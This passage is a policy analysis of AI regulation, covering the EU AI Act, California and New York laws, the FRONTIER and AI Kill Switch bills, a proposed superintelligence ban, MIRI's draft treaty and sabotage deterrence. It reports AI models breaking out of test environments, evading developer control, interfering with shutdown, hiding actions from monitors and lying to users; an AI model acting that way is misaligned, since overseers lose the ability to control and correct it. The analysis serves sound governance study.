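Limits on human cloning have lasted longer. After scientists in Scotland announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people and asked private researchers not to attempt it. Many countries later made it a crime to produce a cloned baby. The House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003 but the Senate did not, so the United States has no such federal law. Nobody has produced a verified human clone, although Chinese scientists reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys.

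In both cases the limits applied mainly to experiments, and scientists could still publish and discuss their methods. An AI law written the same way would have the best chance of surviving in American courts. It would also face more pressure than the cloning rules have. Few people want a cloned baby, and the procedure risks obvious harm to the child, whereas a better training method could bring a company large profits and a government military advantages.

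## National laws, from disclosure duties to a criminal ban

Bills before the U.S. Congress would constrain AI developers far more than the disclosure and reporting laws that governments have enacted. Depending on the bill, officials could halt a model, developers would need approval, or people could go to prison for building superintelligence.

### Disclosure

Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document how it built the model, give technical information to firms that build products on it, and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the company must normally also test the model for serious dangers and reduce them, secure the weights, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026.

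California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The developer largely sets its own standard. California can punish it for violating its framework or lying about it, but has little power to demand a stricter one.

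New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal FRONTIER Act lists Illinois's SB 315 alongside both as a closely related state law. The FRONTIER Act would displace much of what all three state laws require.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for every company's framework, so companies could no longer decide for themselves how little to promise.

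A large developer would also have to register, name its main owners and pay a fee before developing or running a frontier model. This is much weaker than a licence because the bill does not explicitly let the Under Secretary reject a complete form. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, which is very little for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI.

### Outside audits and incident reports

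The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have an annual audit of whether they followed their own rules. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization." The organization would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate, including for models used only internally.

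The bill treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, so a verifier who counted only lives could approve the model if it seemed likely to save 101. A developer could justify a larger risk by promising larger benefits, a trade that supporters of a ban on superintelligence would reject.

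California has also enacted SB 813, on independent verification. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have been voluntary for developers. The Los Angeles Times reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order in September 2026 to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

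Incident reports keep officials informed between audits. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act also sets a 72-hour limit, and it requires a company to alert law enforcement within 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury.

The federal bill would require a company to report a stolen model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, this requirement covers any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within three days of learning enough to believe it had happened.

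### Power to halt a model

The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the market. American officials have had to improvise with export controls, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Congress wrote the export-control laws mainly to keep technology from foreign buyers, and they don't specify how dangerous a model must be before officials can cut off everyone's access.

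The FRONTIER Act would create such a test. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." That means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident would have to involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

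The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary issued a provisional order, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold one and decide. The Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order, which would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings.

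Courts could not review a provisional order on its own, except on constitutional grounds, so a company might lose six weeks of work because of a mistaken order. But without this limit, a lawsuit could delay an order until it was too late. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so the company could not avoid the order by distilling the original model into a new one.

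*Congress moves at tech pace* objects that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events. For instance, they would have learned of the Hugging Face break-in quickly, but could have stopped the model only if they expected it to do something far worse.

The emergency procedure would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would know what to expect, and could sue if an official used another power for the same purpose. Export controls would remain available for other reasons, such as keeping a model from China, so a court might have to decide why an official had actually imposed them.

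The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials act on smaller events, but only after something had gone wrong. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after an incident.

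An incident would qualify if a model's unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in economic damage. It would also qualify if the model interfered with a shutdown or hid its actions from a monitoring system, even if it did no further harm. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but asking would not suspend the order.

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." All the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed happened during tests. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that a test is no longer structured once the model gets out onto the internet, but the companies would have a plausible defence. The sponsors may not have had such a case in mind, because their text is dated July 13, before OpenAI disclosed its incident.

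A kill switch also works only on copies the developer controls. If the developer has published the model's weights, a shutdown order cannot stop people from running copies they have downloaded.

### Approval before development or release

Hawley's bill, S. 2938, comes close to requiring approval, because nobody could release an advanced system without joining the Energy Department's testing programme. Officials could demand the developer's code, training data and weights. But release would not depend on the test results, so a developer that cooperated fully could still sell a model with alarming results.

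The Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements, within 360 days of the bill becoming law. Officials would also develop options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since it went to committee in September 2025.

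Under the Sanders–Casar bill, once the initial pause ended, companies would have to submit plans to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing one to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar defended this by saying that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry."

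He is right that companies cannot sell drugs or aircraft until a regulator has approved them. But those regulators have decades of experience with clinical trials and flight tests, whereas the new department would depend on the immature tests described earlier. Under a strict secretary, the pause might continue in practice long after it officially ended.

### A criminal ban

The strictest part of the Sanders–Casar bill bans superintelligence, with no approval process. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

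An individual who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forcing the company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. The case for such severe penalties is that a company expecting enormous profits might treat any fine as a cost of doing business.

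Dissolution would also punish employees and customers who had nothing to do with the violation. And it could lead to the sale of the forbidden model, because a company that closes normally sells its assets to pay its creditors, and the model might be its most valuable asset. The department would need to take control of the weights before any sale, and it might have to delay destroying them because prosecutors could need the model as evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, requires a company to preserve the weights after a shutdown order.

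The Sanders–Casar bill would make it U.S. policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and the new department would work on them with the State Department. The domestic ban would not depend on other countries' agreement. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach."

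| Measure | What triggers it | Main authority | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Putting a model on the EU market; extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; the heavier duties also require revenue above $500 million | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force |
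| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | State attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Department | $1 million a day for most violations; $10 million a day and 10 years in prison for defying an emergency order | Bill |
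| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing worth over $100 million and revenue of at least $500 million | Department of Homeland Security | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an order | Bill |
| S. 2938 | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | No upper limit; at least $1 million a day | Bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence; the pause covers training of at least 10²⁵ operations | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Dissolution; 20 years in prison | Bill |

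A company that ignored a FRONTIER Act emergency order for the full 90 days could owe $900 million in daily fines. Prison is possible only if someone defied the order wilfully. The European fine rises with turnover above €500 million, the point at which 3% of turnover exceeds €15 million. California's fines have a much lower limit of $1 million per violation, and probably deter large companies more through bad publicity than through the cost.

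### One training run under these laws

Suppose a Californian company with $1 billion in annual revenue from AI plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the practical speed given earlier, the run would need about 35 million chip-hours, so 100,000 H100s would finish it in about two weeks. The next table shows which measures would apply if all the bills had become law.

| Measure | If the company sells the model | If it uses the model only internally |
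|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it sells in Europe | Probably not, at least for research |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Depends on the price of computing | No, unless officials change the definition |
| S. 2938 | No | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | Yes |

Before selling the model in Europe, the company would have to test it, reduce any systemic risks and protect the weights. It would also have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The company would know this before the run started, because it planned to use five times that much compute.

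The run is half the 10²⁶-operation threshold in SB 53, the RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938. But SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count later training toward the threshold. If the company added more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations of post-training, the model would pass it and the company would have to publish a report before release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could also halt the model in an emergency.

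The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold by the cost of computing power, not the amount. It covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, valued at a cloud market price determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security. This run would reach that threshold at about $2.88 per chip-hour. At $2.50 it would cost $87 million and fall outside the bill, while at $3.50 it would cost $122 million and be covered. The bill's wording might also include computing used for earlier experiments, which would make it easier for officials to cover the model. If the model were covered, the company would have to be able to shut it down and would have to report any qualifying incident within 15 days.

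Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company could not start the run during the pause. After the pause, it would need a charter, and it would have to submit its plan before development and get approval before release. If the department concluded that the planned model would be superintelligent, the company could never build it.

If the company keeps the model to itself and uses it to help design a successor, only the Sanders–Casar bill, of all the measures in the table, would clearly cover the model, because the bill regulates development itself. The EU Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. However, its preamble says the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk, so lawyers could argue over whether the Act covers a model that a company uses widely in its business but never sells. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only technology that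 a company offers to others, although the Secretary could revise that definition by rule.

A larger internal model would face more scrutiny. If this company trained one with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 would require it to send California summaries of the risks. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary halt internal use in an emergency, and S. 2938 would require the company to join the testing programme even if it never released the model.

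But several of these duties also depend on revenue. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars and sold nothing would not need to publish a framework under SB 53 or undergo an annual audit under the FRONTIER Act, though it would still have to report serious incidents. A company that intended to build superintelligence without first selling anything might be in a similar position.

Another weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that the Under Secretary could raise its compute threshold but not lower it. Scher and colleagues assume that training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be trained with 5 × 10²⁵ in a year. A company could therefore get that model under the threshold by waiting a year to train it.

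### Whether officials could enforce them

Vague definitions matter most where prison is a possible penalty. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence and also systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which Roll Call says include the capacity to deceive humans. Scher and colleagues say that current models already lie to users, so a literal reading could ban products on sale today. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The department could set a clear threshold for deception, but until it did, developers would have to guess which systems were banned.

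Prosecutors could avoid much of this difficulty by charging companies with simpler offences. Proving that a company used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model without a charter would be far easier than proving that the model was superintelligent. The FRONTIER Act limits the problem differently, because someone could go to prison only for wilfully violating an order that had already named the model and described what the company must stop doing.

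Officials would still get most of their information from the companies. A developer could avoid reporting an incident by not looking for one, because the 72-hour deadline starts only once it has learned enough to believe that an incident occurred. A false estimate of training compute could also keep a model outside the law. The bills do include several checks. Under the FRONTIER Act, members of the public, including employees, could report incidents confidentially, and verifiers could demand unredacted records. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue subpoenas and, after an order, conduct on-site inspections.

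The verifiers may not be fully independent, because each developer would choose its own. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bonds that later failed. The FRONTIER Act would require rules on conflicts of interest, and a verifier could lose its licence if it missed serious weaknesses in a model it assessed. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent. However, victims of a disaster could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, not for carelessness.

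The government would also need people who understand frontier models. The main federal pay scale is capped a little below $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI researchers earn. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules, and that work would fall to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which reportedly lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

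The best argument for private verifiers is probably that they could pay staff more than the government does. But they would recruit from the same small group of experts, many of whom have worked for the companies they would assess, and officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a poor assessment. Hawley's choice of the Energy Department makes sense in this respect, because its national laboratories already run supercomputers and do classified weapons research. A new department, as the Sanders–Casar bill proposes, would take longer to become competent, and advanced development would remain paused in the meantime.

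### Moving abroad

A company could also avoid a national ban by training in another country. With 10,000 H100s, the run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about five months. Many countries could host a data centre of that size, and the company might rent the chips. Moving the company itself would be harder, because the company would have to persuade its researchers to emigrate and might lose investors and customers.

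Laws that apply to sales are hard to escape in this way. A company that wants European customers must follow the EU Act wherever it trained its model, and the Sanders–Casar approval requirement would presumably apply to American sales in the same way. A company that wanted a powerful model only for its own use would lose much less by giving up both markets.

Congress could make it a crime for Americans to develop superintelligence abroad. It would need to say so clearly, because American courts presume that a statute applies only within the country. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with development abroad. Its emergency orders would bind a company's affiliates and successors, as well as anyone who knowingly worked with them on the forbidden activity, so a company could not legally hand a suspended project to its foreign subsidiary. A project that began abroad under a foreign company would be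 much harder to reach.

The United States could also use its influence over the supply of chips. In March 2026, Senator Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. According to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws protecting people from AI's dangers. Without that restriction, the moratorium would encourage companies to build elsewhere. A country that wanted their business could still pass a weak law and claim to qualify, or use chips it had already imported.

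Sanders argues that the United States and China will have to cooperate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. This is his answer to the objection that if the United States halted alone, China would overtake it. His bill would use export controls as well as diplomacy. His argument supports a ban that China has joined better than one the United States starts alone.

The incentive to leave also depends on what a law requires. Few companies would move their researchers overseas to avoid publishing a safety framework, but a company that faced dissolution for building its most valuable product would have a much stronger reason to move.

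## Responding to violators and to countries that stay out

If inspectors find a forbidden training run, or a company moves one to a country outside the treaty, other governments have to decide how to respond. Their options range from a diplomatic question to an air strike. Similar agreements often don't mention the possibility of force, but the MIRI draft does, because Scher and colleagues think a clear threat deters better.

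### From a complaint to an air strike

Under the draft, a member that suspects another of cheating sends it a notice, with copies to the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is unconvincing, the complaining member can ask the council to step in. It can also request a challenge inspection immediately if it has credible information.

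Once the council approves an inspection, the host government must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The accused and the accuser must both approve the inspectors, and no member has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

The deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but a data centre could do a lot of computing before they pass. If the accuser waits five days for an explanation and another day for access, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, twice the draft's upper limit.

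If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing its chips, and destroying its hardware by military force. A member can also take such action without a recommendation if it has credible evidence that someone is trying, or is about to try, to develop superintelligence in breach of the draft's rules. Except in an emergency, the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

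| Step in the MIRI draft | Against whom | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for an explanation | Members | Any member |
| Challenge inspection | Members | Executive Council, by consensus |
| Extra monitoring, or surrender of chips | Members that have broken the agreement | Executive Council, by consensus |
| Economic sanctions and visa bans | Members and non-members | The council can call for them; any government can impose its own |
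| Denial of AI chips and chip-making equipment | Non-members | Refusal is the default; only the technical body can authorise a sale |
| Sabotage, seizure or military force | Members and non-members | Any member; the council reviews the action afterwards |

A government that attacks must try to limit harm to civilians, and may not annex territory or use the attack to change a regime. It must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, but a member whose data centre had just been bombed might break that promise, and non-members have not made it.

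The council's voting rule weakens these safeguards. Either the United States or China could veto a finding that it had cheated or attacked without good reason, as well as an inspection on its own territory. Neither needs permission to attack the other, so the draft makes it procedurally easier for them to bomb each other's suspected data centres than to inspect them. The version that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives members the same power to attack but has no inspection veto.

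The legal basis for force is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs. Many international lawyers accept force before an attack only when the attack is imminent, and a training run is not obviously an attack. The Security Council could authorise force, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto the authorisation.

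### When a threat is enough

A simple calculation shows how large a sanction has to be. Let *d* be the chance that others detect a violation in time to stop it, *B* the benefit to the cheating state if it succeeds, and *S* the cost of the sanction if it is caught. The state expects to gain from cheating if

(1 − *d*)*B* > *dS*

To deter it, the sanction must therefore exceed (1 − *d*)/*d* times the benefit. That threshold is a quarter of the benefit if *d* is 0.8 and about 2.3 times the benefit if *d* is 0.3.

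Even good inspections can lose much of their deterrent effect if a state doubts that other governments will act on what inspectors find. Suppose the state expects other governments to respond only half the time, and to let it keep what it built otherwise. If the chance of detection is 0.8, the chance of being stopped and punished is then only 0.4. To deter the state, the sanction must exceed 1.5 times the benefit of violating, instead of a quarter of it.

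*B* is the hardest term to estimate. A government that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage, such as permanent military dominance, may see a benefit too large for any trade sanction to offset. It may also fear that a rival will dominate it if it holds back. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that such high stakes make deterrence volatile, although a cautious leader might still refuse a gamble that looks favourable on average. The formula does not account for such caution.

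Belief that superintelligence would endanger its own builder, by contrast, reduces the sanction needed to deter cheating. Suppose a government thinks success carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe ten times as bad as the benefit *B* is good. The expected value of success is then 0.9*B* − 0.1 × 10*B*, or −0.1*B*, so the government would not want to cheat even if nobody could catch it. If it puts the chance at 5%, success is still worth 0.45*B*, and the sanction needed is less than half as large as it would be if the government saw no such risk.

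This holds only if the government thinks its restraint will keep superintelligence from being built. If it expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway, it faces the danger regardless and might prefer to be first. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has given a similar reason for taking part in the race. Evidence that rivals are complying is therefore valuable even to a government that would cheat only if it thought others were cheating.

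When one side breaks an arms treaty, the other often stops complying too, as the United States did in 2019 when it left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations. But a government that believes superintelligence would kill everyone can't credibly threaten to build one in retaliation, so it would have to threaten something else.

### Iran and North Korea

Sanctions on nuclear programmes have a mixed record. UN sanctions probably helped persuade Iran to accept the limits and inspections of the 2015 deal, in return for relief from most of the sanctions. But after the United States left the deal, Iran expanded its enrichment again, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear facilities. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and carried out five more tests by 2017 despite increasingly severe sanctions.

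Iran did not have a bomb when it made its nuclear deal, so it could accept limits on its nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief. The UN imposed its nuclear sanctions on North Korea only after the country's first test, when complying would have meant giving up a weapon it already had. Sanctions imposed after a country had trained a forbidden model would resemble the North Korean case, and the country could also hide copies of the model.

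### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues think every country must stop, because if just the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect the two countries to bring in nearly everyone else, first by offering security and supervised access to AI infrastructure, then by imposing sanctions if necessary.

Much of the members' leverage would come from the chip supply chain. A country that cannot buy from Nvidia may now be able to buy from Huawei. If China joined, its companies would also have to refuse to sell to non-members, leaving them with no major supplier of AI chips. Under the draft, members would also need authorisation to sell non-members any other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced processes, or the equipment to make them. These chips include the processors in modern phones and computers,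 so staying out could damage a country's whole electronics industry.

Members also need the council's consent to transfer chip-making equipment to each other, because a country might otherwise join, build its own chip factories and then leave. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, but members could withdraw that access, and access to AI models, to increase the pressure.

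Denying a country new chips doesn't affect the chips it already has. A holdout with 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ in less than ten months. Members would therefore need to cut off supplies before potential holdouts built up large stocks. Using force against a country with nuclear weapons, such as India, Pakistan or Israel, would be dangerous, so members would probably have to rely on offering it better terms, perhaps including a seat on the council.

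A country that leaves the treaty could be more dangerous than one that never joined, because it may have thousands of chips ready to use. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using AI, accepting that other governments would have less time to react if a country left.

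Some proposals would also make leaving a treaty harder. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each side permanently disable the other's clusters, or manufacturers could make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. Each method would make punishment faster and more certain. But a switch that can stop a forbidden training run can also shut down the AI that hospitals and banks depend on, and a hostile government or a hacker might use it that way.

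### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. Under MAIM, a state would not try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

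The attacks would escalate in steps. A rival might first secretly degrade a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally strike data centres or targets unrelated to AI. To keep this arrangement stable, the three propose that governments explain their escalation steps in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems as one possible red line. He expects such a project would need months to produce superintelligence, during which rivals could notice and disrupt it.

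States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against North Korea's. It suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default but would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

The greatest difficulty may be knowing when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling chips and order sabotage, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. It is just as possible to miss a real advance, because a better algorithm can bring rapid progress without any new buildings. This is largely why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. If each side fears an imminent attack,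 each also has a motive to strike first. Spies who can assess a rival's progress may also be able to steal its methods, which would speed up the race.

MIRI adds that companies automate research gradually, so there may be no single moment that clearly justifies an attack. It also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. A developer whose training run is corrupted can restart from an earlier saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress. The war games were few and used invented rules, so they are weak evidence about what real governments could do.

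If sabotage only delays a project, a government that wants to stop it may have to threaten something worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that developers may eventually protect their projects so well against hacking and covert sabotage that rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Each side would then have to choose between accepting the other's progress and risking a war.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford questions whether a lead in AI would be decisive. A country that fell behind could probably still protect enough of its nuclear weapons to retaliate. If so, it would have less reason to risk a war by attacking its rival's data centres. He also rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A government that retaliates after a nuclear strike knows it has been attacked, whereas under MAIM it would have to attack first, based on a guess about what a project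 might become.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance. They argue that governments will be tempted to use sabotage whether or not anyone proposes it, so it is sensible to make that temptation less dangerous. This is a good argument for hotlines and agreed warnings, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would work.

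MIRI would move the red line to something easier to see, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Its draft treaty comes close to this. An earlier red line gives governments more time to respond and makes them less likely to mistake a permitted project for a forbidden one. But they would have to threaten force over data centres that were still far from producing anything dangerous, and a rival might not believe the threat.

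## The United States and international declarations on AI

Since 2023, governments have mostly dealt with the dangers of AI through non-binding declarations rather than enforceable treaties. The United States endorsed the texts of three of the four AI summits held since then and refused to endorse the other.

### Four summits

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." They agreed to identify shared risks and to write their own policies for dealing with them, which could differ by country. The declaration put no limit on what anyone could build. Vice President Kamala Harris argued that a government could both protect the public and encourage innovation. The declaration required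 little new action from the United States, because two days earlier President Joe Biden had ordered the largest developers to report their safety tests.

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from the United States, 26 other countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. China did not sign. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo argued for safety work partly on commercial grounds, because she expected it to build trust and so speed up adoption.

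At the same summit, sixteen companies went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that each company would help set for itself. No summit has come closer to a prohibition on development, but the promise was voluntary and no government made it.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a less demanding statement. About 60 signatories, including China, India and France, agreed that AI should be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and environmentally sustainable. They also wanted to avoid concentrated markets and coordinate more on international governance, but they only noted the promises companies had made in Seoul.

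The United States declined to sign the Paris statement and published no point-by-point objection, so Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is the best guide to its reasons. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that he also referred to "hand-wringing about safety." His warning about regulation was much more relevant to the EU's laws, which applied whether or not the United States signed, than to the statement, which regulated nothing.

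The United Kingdom also declined to sign, but for almost the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

Both countries signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Brookings describes the summit as more of a trade show than a policy conference, and the declaration was mainly about spreading AI's benefits. According to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the signatories "took note" of a voluntary charter on access to basic AI resources and a voluntary platform for sharing what countries learn. Diplomats use "took note" to acknowledge a document without endorsing its contents.

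Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). He argued that bureaucracies and centralised control would hold back adoption, and that governance had to be local because people's needs differ. He also invited other countries to build their AI on American chips and models, with help from several U.S. lenders and a new corps of technical volunteers.

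Kratsios could reject global governance and still endorse the declaration because it created no governing body or binding rules. Brookings suggests that the endorsement might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. But the Paris statement wasn't binding either, so the lack of binding rules can't explain why Washington signed one text and refused the other. The subject probably mattered more, since a declaration about adopting AI suits a government that is trying to export it, while the Paris statement emphasized market concentration, the environment and international coordination.

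Published counts of the New Delhi signatories differ. News On AIR gave 88 on February 21, the day after the summit ended, and Brookings gave 91 about three weeks later. Late endorsements would explain the difference. Both totals include countries and international organisations. Brookings also says the United States "joined" the 91, which would make 92 if taken literally.

### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

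Under Biden, the United States helped lead the UN's work on AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. A few months later it adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping poorer countries develop AI. In September 2024, governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on how to govern it. The Assembly set up both in August 2025.

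Neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue has much power. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence once a year without prescribing policy, and they are not allowed to study military AI. At the Global Dialogue, which first met in July 2026, governments exchange views and the chairs write a summary.

The Trump administration nevertheless opposed the panel. Kratsios had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Many American allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI.

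The panel cannot dictate anything, so the objection makes more sense as a worry that the panel could lead to binding rules. Governments set up the UN's scientific panel on climate change in 1988 and adopted the first climate treaty four years later. A government that wants no binding rules on AI therefore has some reason to oppose the panel, but by staying out it gives up influence over reports that will be published anyway.

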